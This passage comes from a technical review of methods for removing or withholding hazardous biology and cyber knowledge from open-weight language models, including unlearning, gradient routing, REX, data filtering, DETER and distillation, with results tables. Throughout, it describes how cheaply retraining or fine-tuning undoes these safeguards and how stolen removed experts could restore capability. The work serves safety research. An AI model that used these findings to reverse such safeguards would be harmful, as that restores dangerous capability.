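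Unlearning methods also suppress knowledge less firmly than stabilised soil binds metals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that retraining has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes unlearning as obscuring hazardous knowledge. An open-weight developer who relies on one of these methods should assume that the released model still contains the knowledge.

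RepSelect is the only in-place method here with a serious claim to removing knowledge, and it makes it too early to rule out removal by in-place unlearning. However, its results don't yet establish removal. They could mean that it destroyed most of what was specific to the hazardous facts, or that it placed an obstruction in directions that short retraining rarely touches, as it was designed to do. Comparing it with a never-exposed model, both in relearning and under trained decoders, would help distinguish these explanations.

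## Can hazardous knowledge be gathered into one part of a model and cut out?

Localisation, unlike in-place unlearning, confines the chosen knowledge to a marked part of the model, which the developer then deletes. It is the closest counterpart to phytoextraction.

An ordinary model doesn't hold its hazardous knowledge in one part, so the developer has to create that part. The developer can do this during pretraining, by controlling which weights learn from which text, or afterwards, by drawing knowledge the model already has into new weights. The first approach is rather like planting the crop before the pollutant arrives, and only the second resembles cleaning up a polluted field. Most of the evidence comes from the first.

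### Controlling where a model learns

Ordinary training shifts every weight after each batch of text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of the shifts, depending on the text. In a simple version, each update is

new weights = old weights − η · (**m** × gradient)

where the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises with each weight, η is a small constant, and **m** has a 1 for every weight that may learn from this text and a 0 for every weight that may not. A developer could, for example, let only one small group of weights learn from papers about viruses.

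Cloud and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, with a model of 28 million weights. They added spare neurons, steered what the model learned from stories about trees and forests into those neurons, and deleted them after training. A little more training on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. When every tree story was labelled, the method resisted retraining about as well as RMU, after allowing for the general harm it did, but less well than leaving the tree stories out of the training text. When some labels were missing, it did better than leaving out only the labelled stories.

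This early version proved rough in a larger test, in which the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "vaccine", to a marked region of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the region did more damage on ordinary web text, where the loss rose by 1.94, than on virology text, where it rose by 1.69. After a short repair on web text and brief retraining on virology, the loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on virology and 0.03 higher on web text. The remaining effect was fairly specific to virology but small, since a rise of 0.18 means that the model gives the actual next piece of text roughly 17% less probability.

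### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve one attention head and a few dozen neurons in every layer for the target subject, in this case biology. They then train the model differently on each of three groups of text.

| Training text | Marked part while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
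|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | In use | Marked part only |
| Unlabelled | In use | All |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | All except the marked part |

Labelled biology data therefore can't change the general weights, which are also trained to work without the marked ones. After training, the developer sets every marked weight to zero.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) shows why that practice matters. It describes an attempt to confine memorised passages to marked neurons by restricting updates in much the same way. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, and deleting the marked neurons still made it worse at predicting other text. Training was also slow with the 2024 version of gradient routing. A model trained with it on Wikipedia finished about where a model trained on filtered text had been a fifth of the way through. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to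 the method blocking the training signal as it travels back through the network, which also distorts the updates to other weights. SGTM computes all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

They tested SGTM on a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which left out the biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

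The table also gives a *compute penalty*. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn (million tokens) | Penalty on biology (%) | Penalty on neighbouring subjects (%) | Penalty on general subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 | – | – | – |
| Weak filter | 85 | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 92 | 96 | 67 | −15 |
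| SGTM | 92 | 99 | 38 | 5 |

A high penalty on biology is the aim. The filtered models gained on general subjects because they had the same number of training steps and spent more of them on those subjects. SGTM had a penalty of 5% on general subjects (6% elsewhere in the paper), which would be expensive for a developer whose training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

If the strictly filtered model counts as never exposed, Chundawat and colleagues' index comes to 1.0 for SGTM and 0.14 for RMU. This is the result one would expect from removal, and retraining on biology text itself is a harder test than further training on unrelated material. But SGTM's model was slightly worse at everything, and a worse model may learn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore also retrained filtered models that they had stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM's. In the later stages, SGTM's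 model relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one, so its resistance is probably equal to a filter's.

Even before the cut, with its marked part still in place, the model had a penalty of 85% on biology. The masking had stopped it from learning most of the biology, so there was little to cut out. With looser masking and a larger marked part, the penalty on biology was 30% before the cut and 88% after it. This is better evidence of extraction, because the model had the knowledge and lost it with the marked part. But the relearning figure of 92 million tokens comes from the version with strict masking, so it doesn't show how well the removal lasts in the looser version.

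All of these results come from very small models. These were too weak for the WMDP test to be meaningful, so loss on biology articles served as a proxy for dangerous ability. Hazardous material is also likely to make up much less than 3.7% of real training text.

### Absorption and leakage

A developer who can label hazardous text well enough to route it could also leave it out of the training data. The argument for localising the knowledge instead is that labels are never complete. When a filter misses a dangerous passage, the model learns from it as from any other text. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from a missed passage seems to end up in the marked part of the model anyway.

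Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. They suggest that labelled text first builds features in the marked part that help to predict the subject. When the model later trains on unlabelled text about the same subject, those features would already be active and reduce its errors, so the rest of the model would be under less pressure to learn the same thing. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's activity. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

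Shilov and colleagues tested directly for absorption in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They fed it test stories with all masking off and measured how much each story would change the weights in each part of the model. Spanish stories would change the marked part much more than English ones, but the two languages would change the general weights by similar amounts. Judged by size alone, the general weights should have learned a good deal of Spanish, but the scores after deletion suggest that they learned little. The researchers think the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size, but they haven't shown this.

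They measured the outcome as *leakage*:

leakage = Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish text that the model read

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, by definition. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million weights to 64 million, and in the largest it stayed at 2% or below even when 40% of the Spanish had no label.

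The trend is encouraging, but Spanish is an unusually easy target because its words rarely occur in English stories, so a model can easily distinguish the two. A paper on making a virus more transmissible shares nearly all its vocabulary with a paper on vaccines. Features that help to predict the first will often help to predict the second, so the general weights will tend to learn them whatever the marked part does. I expect more leakage with this kind of material than with Spanish, though none of these studies measured it.

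### Separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small networks called modules to every layer, one for each subject. During training on virology text, the general part of the model and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, but the general part learns from it only some of the time (half in the main experiments). Leaving a module out after training removes knowledge of its subject, and the provider can choose a different combination of modules for each group of users.

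Sometimes letting the general part of the model learn from hazardous text is a compromise between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving other abilities. In a test on children's stories, never letting the general part learn from the text targeted for removal removed the targeted knowledge most effectively, but left the model weaker on the subjects it was meant to keep. Always letting it learn from that text had the opposite effect.

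Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = *s*(loss of the tested model) ÷ *s*(loss of the ordinary model)

where *s* is the number of training steps after which an ordinary model reached a given loss on that subject. They obtain *s* by fitting a curve to the ordinary model's progress:

loss = *A* · (*s* + *s*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−α</sup>

with *A*, *s*<sub>0</sub> and α as fitted constants. A ratio of 0.6 means that the tested model is where the ordinary one was after 60% of its training. Loss falls slowly late in training, so small differences in loss become large differences in the ratio. If α were 0.1 and *s*<sub>0</sub> zero, a loss only 5% higher would give a ratio of 0.61.

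The next table gives the ratios for the children's stories, where the subjects were themes such as alien encounters. MaxEnt is an in-place unlearning method.

| Method | General stories | Theme kept | Themes removed | Themes removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

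A ratio of 0.77 on a removed theme is close to the 0.78 of the filtered models, which were trained without those stories, so it does not show that removal failed. This background level is high because learning to write any children's story teaches most of what is needed to write one about aliens. GRAM fell to the background level and stayed there after retraining, while MaxEnt did not match it before or after retraining.

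In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models of 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed much like separately filtered models, and it needed one training run to provide the five versions, where filtering needed five. In a model of 400 million weights with only half of the training text labelled, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. This result supports the case for absorption on material closer to the real problem than Spanish.

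When the labels were complete, a simpler approach did as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, then froze its weights and taught each subject to a small add-on. The main model never learns the subject, so there is nothing to extract from it. Unlike this approach, GRAM coped with missing labels, and its modules worked better in combination.

GRAM performed similarly to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed more knowledge as models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models learn mostly general language from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject, so removing the subject takes more away. Larger models also resisted retraining better, but partly because of how the test was designed. Every model was retrained on about half a million tokens per subject, which was about a fifth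 of the smallest model's original training text on that subject and about 0.2% of the largest model's. Comparisons between GRAM and filtering at the same size are still fair, but the trend doesn't show that a determined group would find larger models harder to retrain.

The result at 5 billion weights also calls for caution because it comes from a single run that used a different method of combining updates. In that run, GRAM did better on the subject it kept than expected from the trend. The researchers attribute this to a setting they should have lowered when they changed the method. They also don't know whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its leading models.

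The same method may also work on unwanted behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a version for reinforcement learning in which detected examples of the behaviour update only a removable add-on.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tries to extract knowledge from an already trained model, which SGTM and GRAM cannot do. It works on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three open-weight models tested, has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

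REX begins by finding the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does. For each expert *i* it computes

Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(hazardous) − *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(ordinary)

where *f* is how often the router picks that expert. The subtraction matters because some experts are busy on every kind of text, and copying those would capture nothing specific. REX copies the eight experts with the largest Δ in each layer and turns down the originals, by half in the case of Qwen3.5.

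Further training then separates the two kinds of knowledge by updating only the copies on hazardous text and only the original experts on ordinary text, which passes through the model without the copies. Because this training doesn't reinforce the hazardous knowledge in the originals, they should gradually lose it. Additional loss terms push the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep ordinary text away from them. On biology, the copies' share of the router's weighting rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

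The developer then deletes the copies. Some knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts of the model that this training does not change, so REX ends with a light round of RMU.

On Qwen3.5, the WMDP biology score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, from which they had removed the life sciences, and the score ended at 42.8%. A model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3% on the same fine-tuning data. The share of the removal that lasted is

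kept share = (original score − score after fine-tuning) ÷ (original score − score before fine-tuning)

For REX this is 40.4 ÷ 50.8, or about 80%, and for RMU it is 4.9 ÷ 39.1, or about 13%. On a second model, Intern-S2, the figures are 53% for REX and 3% for RMU, and on a third, Gemma 4, they are 83% and 36%. Among the methods that hadn't severely damaged the model, REX also had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and subject.

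### How much of this came from the cut?

These figures make REX look better than it is, because only the RMU model was fine-tuned in the form in which it would be released. For REX, the researchers put the extra experts back, fine-tuned the whole model, and then cut the experts out again. Anything related to biology that the fine-tuning revived or added could be stored in the experts and removed with them.

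That is a sensible way for a developer to do its own fine-tuning before a release. But someone who downloads the released model has to fine-tune it without the extra experts. In a test closer to that situation, the researchers fine-tuned the model after the cut and the RMU cleanup, with no experts reattached. The table gives WMDP biology scores.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
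|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cut and cleaned model, fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then cut | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| The same RMU cleanup with no deletion | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| RMU cleanup with no deletion, fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

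On Qwen3.5, deleting the experts accounts for 20 of the 51 points the score lost, and the RMU cleanup accounts for the other 31. On Gemma 4, deletion accounts for only 9 of 45 points. Most of the drop on Qwen3.5 therefore comes from RMU, an in-place method known to be easy to reverse.

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning raised the cut model's score to within half a point of its score after deletion alone. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the deletion. If so, the kept share for Qwen3.5 is about 40%, half the headline figure. Since the fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, most of the knowledge that returned must have been in the remaining weights. However, Gemma 4 stayed well below its score after deletion alone, as did all three models on cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 rose only from 28.2% to 35.9%.

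After the same fine-tuning, the models with deleted experts still scored about 16 points lower on biology than models that had received only RMU. The choice of experts also mattered. In a control experiment on Intern-S2, removing the copies lowered the score to 64.3%, whereas removing the same number of original experts at random left it almost unchanged at 78.9%.

Adding the experts back to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which the researchers take as evidence that the knowledge is stored in the experts. But before the cleanup, the same experts had made a difference of only 19 points, and they can't have gained knowledge in between. There are two possible explanations for the larger gain, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The experts may hold second copies of facts that the original experts also had. Reattaching them may also give hazardous text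 a route around the layers that RMU scrambled, so that the model can use knowledge in its remaining weights again.

In soil terms, REX looks like partial extraction followed by stabilisation of what is left. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, extraction removed about a third of the score above guessing, and stabilisation was weak for biology. The REX paper doesn't test retraining on hazardous text, which SGTM's small model withstood as well as a model trained on filtered data. It also doesn't test further fine-tuning of the final released model, which differs from the cut and cleaned model in the table.

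### What else leaves with the harvest

Cutting out hazardous biology also removes some ordinary biology. MMLU, the general exam-style test, has ten subjects in biology and health. Qwen3.5's score on these fell from 86.9% to 66.9% after REX, while its score on all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. The later fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the biology and health subjects after the RMU cleanup without deletion, and 68.2% after REX.

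This is a serious drawback for a model meant to help nurses and students. It may also partly explain why the removal lasts better, because a model with less knowledge of ordinary biology has less from which to reconstruct the hazardous kind. Roland and colleagues warn that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment is consistent with this warning, although the strict filter did worse.

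The removed part still exists unless someone destroys it, just as a crop full of cadmium still has to go to a landfill or a smelter. GRAM and REX are designed to keep it so that approved users can have the full model. In REX, it consists of eight of the 264 experts in each layer, about 3%, and can be put straight back into the public model. A thief who obtained those experts could restore Qwen3.5's biology score to about 81% without retraining the model. A developer that publishes the cut model therefore has to guard the removed experts as closely as the whole original.

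Deleting the experts would help only if no copy of the original model were in circulation. Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 were already public when the researchers modified them, so anyone can download the originals.

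## Can a model be built or rebuilt without the knowledge?

Unlearning and localisation both train a model on hazardous text and then deal with what it learned. A developer can instead leave that text out of the training data (*data filtering*) or transfer the wanted abilities to new weights. In farming, filtering is like keeping cadmium out of the fertiliser, and moving to new weights is like replacing the topsoil.

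Keeping a metal out of soil is usually far cheaper than removing it through decades of harvests or replacing the topsoil, but it doesn't help a field that is already polluted. Every newly pretrained model starts from random numbers, so developers get a new chance at prevention each time. Filtering out the hazardous documents is difficult, though, because the training text runs to hundreds of millions of documents and the hazardous ones look much like useful ones.

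### Filtering the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for hazardous biology in two stages. The first is a list of technical terms, which a language model drew up from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP forget set for biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The second stage is a *classifier*, a small language model fine-tuned to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. It reads only the documents that the word list has flagged, and can still let through a hospital leaflet about pathogens, for example. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model did.

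They then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. Their strong filter dropped every document flagged by the word list, removing 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. Their weak filter was identical in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0%, so the word list and classifier were used together on only the last eleventh of the training text.

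The standard test is flawed, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP biology, compared with 25% for blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached 50%, just four points above a rule that involves no biology. Clues of this kind may also explain part of the margin over guessing in other results, such as Llama's 39% after MANSU and compression.

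They therefore used two stricter versions of the test. The first kept the 868 questions that three other language models had failed to guess from the answers alone. On these, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but somewhat above models treated with circuit breaking, which turns a model's activity on harmful text away from its original direction. The second had 1,076 questions and scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare it with the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

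Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. These tests included 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and a separate test covered school and college biology. Both left out virology because it overlaps too much with the WMDP questions. The results are reassuring for most users, but they don't show how much less useful the model would be to a virology student.

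O'Brien and colleagues also retrained the filtered models on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and report more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining. Retraining on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. Retraining on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which therefore belongs with the methods that stabilise knowledge rather than remove it.

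The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the models' pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of retraining could run thousands. They expect obtaining the text to be the harder part, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. They do not know how much of that material someone would need.

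The filter also had an easier task than one used in practice would. Its word list came from the WMDP forget set, so it targeted the subject matter of the test later used to evaluate it. A developer who wants to exclude dangerous biology in general has to decide which biology counts as dangerous, a question O'Brien and colleagues leave aside.

### Ignorant models that can read

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtered models could use hazardous text that someone gave them. They wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, once on its own and once with the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use a scientific text, which the models had learned from the remaining training data.

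Adding circuit breaking made up for this weakness. A model with both safeguards mostly failed to answer even when it had the abstract, presumably because circuit breaking disrupts its activity on the whole subject, regardless of where the facts come from. The combination also held up better than filtering alone when the prompt contained worked examples and when the testers directly altered the model's internal activity. But no model, with either safeguard or both, held up when testers retrained it and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

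In soil terms, the combination is like clean ground with a binding agent added as a precaution. The two parts work better together because they fail under different conditions. The binding part is still as easy to reverse as before.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, then trained models on the result, hoping the wrong facts would make the right ones harder to learn. The false papers slowed retraining slightly at best, and they often raised scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the tests.

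### Resistance beyond absence

Glarou and Jaggi's DETER adds gradient ascent to pretraining on filtered text, which made relearning medicine take more than 20 times as much medical research text. The next table gives the amounts in millions of tokens. "Words hidden" is a finer kind of filtering that keeps the documents but blanks out their medical words.

| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Words hidden | DETER |
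|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage grows with model size, although the settings at the largest size differed from the others. Two million tokens is still a small amount, roughly the text of fifteen to twenty books or 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every model in the study eventually relearned the knowledge. The advantage also depends on the measure, since on medical exam questions the model with hidden words had caught up with DETER's by the end of retraining.

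The figures for filtering can't be compared directly with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which look far better at 305 million tokens, because the two studies measured different things. The measure used for DETER was how well a model predicts medical papers. A model can get better at that largely by picking up their vocabulary and style, which probably takes little text. Answering questions about particular viruses, as models had to in *Deep Ignorance*, requires particular facts. The twentyfold gain therefore can't be applied to the 305 million tokens.

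Even before any retraining, DETER's model did worse on medical questions than a lack of medical knowledge seems to explain. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers, which is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability. At the largest model size, compared with the unfiltered model, the loss was 1.27 higher for the filtered model and 4.09 higher for DETER's. A model that only lacked medical knowledge should have about the same loss as the filtered model.

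The training method also suggests this. The filtered model never read the medical documents that the filter removed, whereas DETER's model trained on a quarter of them, by volume of text, using gradient ascent, which makes a model less likely to produce the text it trains on. If one of the documents it trained on gave 1948 as the year the World Health Organization began, the training would have made 1948 in particular less likely. By Deeb and Roger's strict definition, DETER's weights could therefore hold more information about the removed documents than the filtered model's weights do, though nobody has tested whether that information can be extracted.

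A high loss at the end of pretraining also doesn't indicate how long the resistance will last. Training software keeps running averages of past updates and uses them to adjust the next ones. When Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share these averages, the models seemed much worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. Keeping the averages separate had a smaller initial effect, but the effect generally lasted better and the method did much less damage to biology.

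DETER is therefore best understood as prevention with an added obstacle. That may be what a developer wants for an open-weight model, where the main concern is how much work a downloader must do to get the knowledge.

### Does protection grow with the model?

*Protein language models* are among the models that matter most for biological risk. They train on the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, not on ordinary text, and learn to fill in hidden amino acids. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are small compared with chatbots, and their developers usually publish the weights. Several developers have left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

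*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. The models' predictions about mutations were scored by their rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.23 either way.

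They then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until these models filled in viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size did. The table shows how much computing this took for the group of viral proteins they tracked at every model size. An exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, and the costs are based on the study's rate for rented hardware.

| Weights in the model | Computing to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
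|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Undoing the protection takes more computing in larger models, partly because they take more computing to train on any text. Between the last two rows, the total computing needed rose three- to sixfold while the computing per token rose 4.1-fold, so the amount of data needed may not have risen. The amount of data clearly did rise between 150 million and 650 million weights. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from less data, since they learn faster, but the larger models also had more to make up.

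Even at the top of the range, the cost is trivial for anyone who would misuse such a model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one retraining run of the length used in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The main obstacle for both kinds of model is the data. Hazardous text takes expertise to collect and sort, whereas most protein sequences are in public databases.

Filtered models also regained some ability without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so it stayed ahead. The filtered model evidently got better at predicting the effects of mutations in general, and that skill carried over to viruses.

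Knowledge of particular virus families carried over much less. Training on some families made a model little better at filling in proteins from the families that the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging because it means controlling access to a dangerous family's sequences could protect more than filtering them from one model. They tested only one model design and trained each version once, and the skills they measured fall well short of the ability to cause harm.

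### Copying behaviour into new weights

Filtering comes too late for a model that already exists. Its developer can still use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. The new model, the student, reads ordinary text and learns to give each possible next token the same probability as the existing model, the teacher. Its loss at each point in the text is

loss = Σ *p* · log(*p*/*q*)

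where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two agree completely.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test the common assumption that an unlearned model is safe if it behaves just like one that never saw the material. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and a second model on the English text alone. The English-only model was the teacher for two students, one that started as the bilingual model and one that started with random weights. By the end, both students gave almost exactly the same probabilities as the teacher, on Korean text as well as English.

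The researchers then trained all three on Korean. The student that had started as the bilingual model relearned it quickly. The student that had started from random numbers took about as long as the teacher, which had never read Korean. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues gave their student the exact behaviour of a never-exposed model as its target, and the old knowledge was still in the weights. This is the clearest evidence so far that behaviour cannot show whether knowledge is gone. It also shows that a better target would not fix in-place unlearning methods such as gradient difference and NPO, which aim at rough substitutes for that behaviour.

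In practice, a developer has no teacher model that was never exposed to the hazardous knowledge, since making one would require filtered text and a full training run. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the original model and used the result to teach a fresh student. The students relearned the knowledge much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered text. The knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights after unlearning did not appear in its outputs, so it did not pass to the student.

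Distillation also needs far fewer labels than filtering, which requires judging every document. Unlearning needs only a sample of what the model should lose, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in these experiments. The rest of the text can stay unsorted because the student learns from the teacher's answers, in which that knowledge is already suppressed.

The result depends on how well the teacher suppresses the knowledge and keeps everything else. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction. A teacher unlearned with another method, MaxEnt, got 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's. Facts may leak from teacher to student in the same way. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered most of a set of news articles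 from unlearned models by drawing many answers to each question, and a student is trained on the full probabilities behind all such answers. Lee and colleagues tried the complete method only on Korean and arithmetic, so it is unknown how many hazardous facts would pass to the student.

### Paying for part of a rebuild

Lee and colleagues also devised a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts from the unlearned model's own weights, damages them, and repairs the damage by distillation. The damaged weights are

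θ<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − α) · θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + α · β · *N*

where *N* is a set of random numbers of the kind with which training usually begins. The developer chooses α between 0 and 1. At 0 the model stays as it was, and at 1 nothing of the old weights is left. The number β sets the strength of the noise and matters less. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then continues until the student has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or until the text runs out.

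More damage takes longer to repair, but it also makes the removal last better. Lee and colleagues measure the gain as

robustness = (*P*<sub>UNDO</sub> − *P*<sub>unlearned</sub>) ÷ (*P*<sub>filtered</sub> − *P*<sub>unlearned</sub>)

where each *P* is a model's performance on the forgotten material after retraining. Suppose that retraining brings an unlearned model back to 80% accuracy and a filtered one to 20%. If UNDO's model reaches 50%, its robustness is 0.5, halfway between the two. On Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the computing spent. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered text for 60% to 80% of the cost.

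That is a modest saving on a full pretraining run. The method is more attractive when developers already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, as they routinely do. Applying unlearning to the large model first would then add little to the cost.

The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, with α at 0.25 and β at 0. Across seven kinds of retraining, the treated models relearned the WMDP material more slowly than models that had only been unlearned. But their general knowledge scores were nearly 5% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between keeping general knowledge and resisting relearning. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining.

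With those settings, the damage removes nothing by itself, because it only multiplies every weight by 0.75, and anyone could reverse that by multiplying by four thirds. Whatever UNDO removed from Gemma must have gone during the distillation that followed, as training rebuilt the model's abilities and overwrote some of what had been there. With so little text, the training probably left the rest intact. A fuller repair on a larger model would be a much better test.

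### Facts and skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights and capabilities close to those of the leading models. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot kept general coding data but removed cyber-related data so that the open weights would not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

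The cuts had a small effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. (NIST, the US standards agency, put K3 at 32% on a different test of the same kind of skill.) K3.1 Pro therefore kept about five sixths of the gain over K3, although it failed twice as often as the version without the cuts, on 19% of tasks rather than 9.5%.

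Moonshot did not build K3.1 Pro without the knowledge. Its launch post on the Kimi website describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which summarises the company's account, the cuts affected a middle stage of training and the reinforcement learning. Anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining was already in the weights. This is comparable to no longer adding a pollutant to soil that already contains plenty of it.

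That explains why the score did not fall below K3's, but not why it rose so far above it. K3 had the same pretraining and solved a third of the tasks, so the extra 48 points must have come from training that passed the filter. Most of that training was presumably general practice in coding and long tasks. Someone who can read a large unfamiliar program, find its faults and keep trying until a fix works already has most of the skills needed to attack it.

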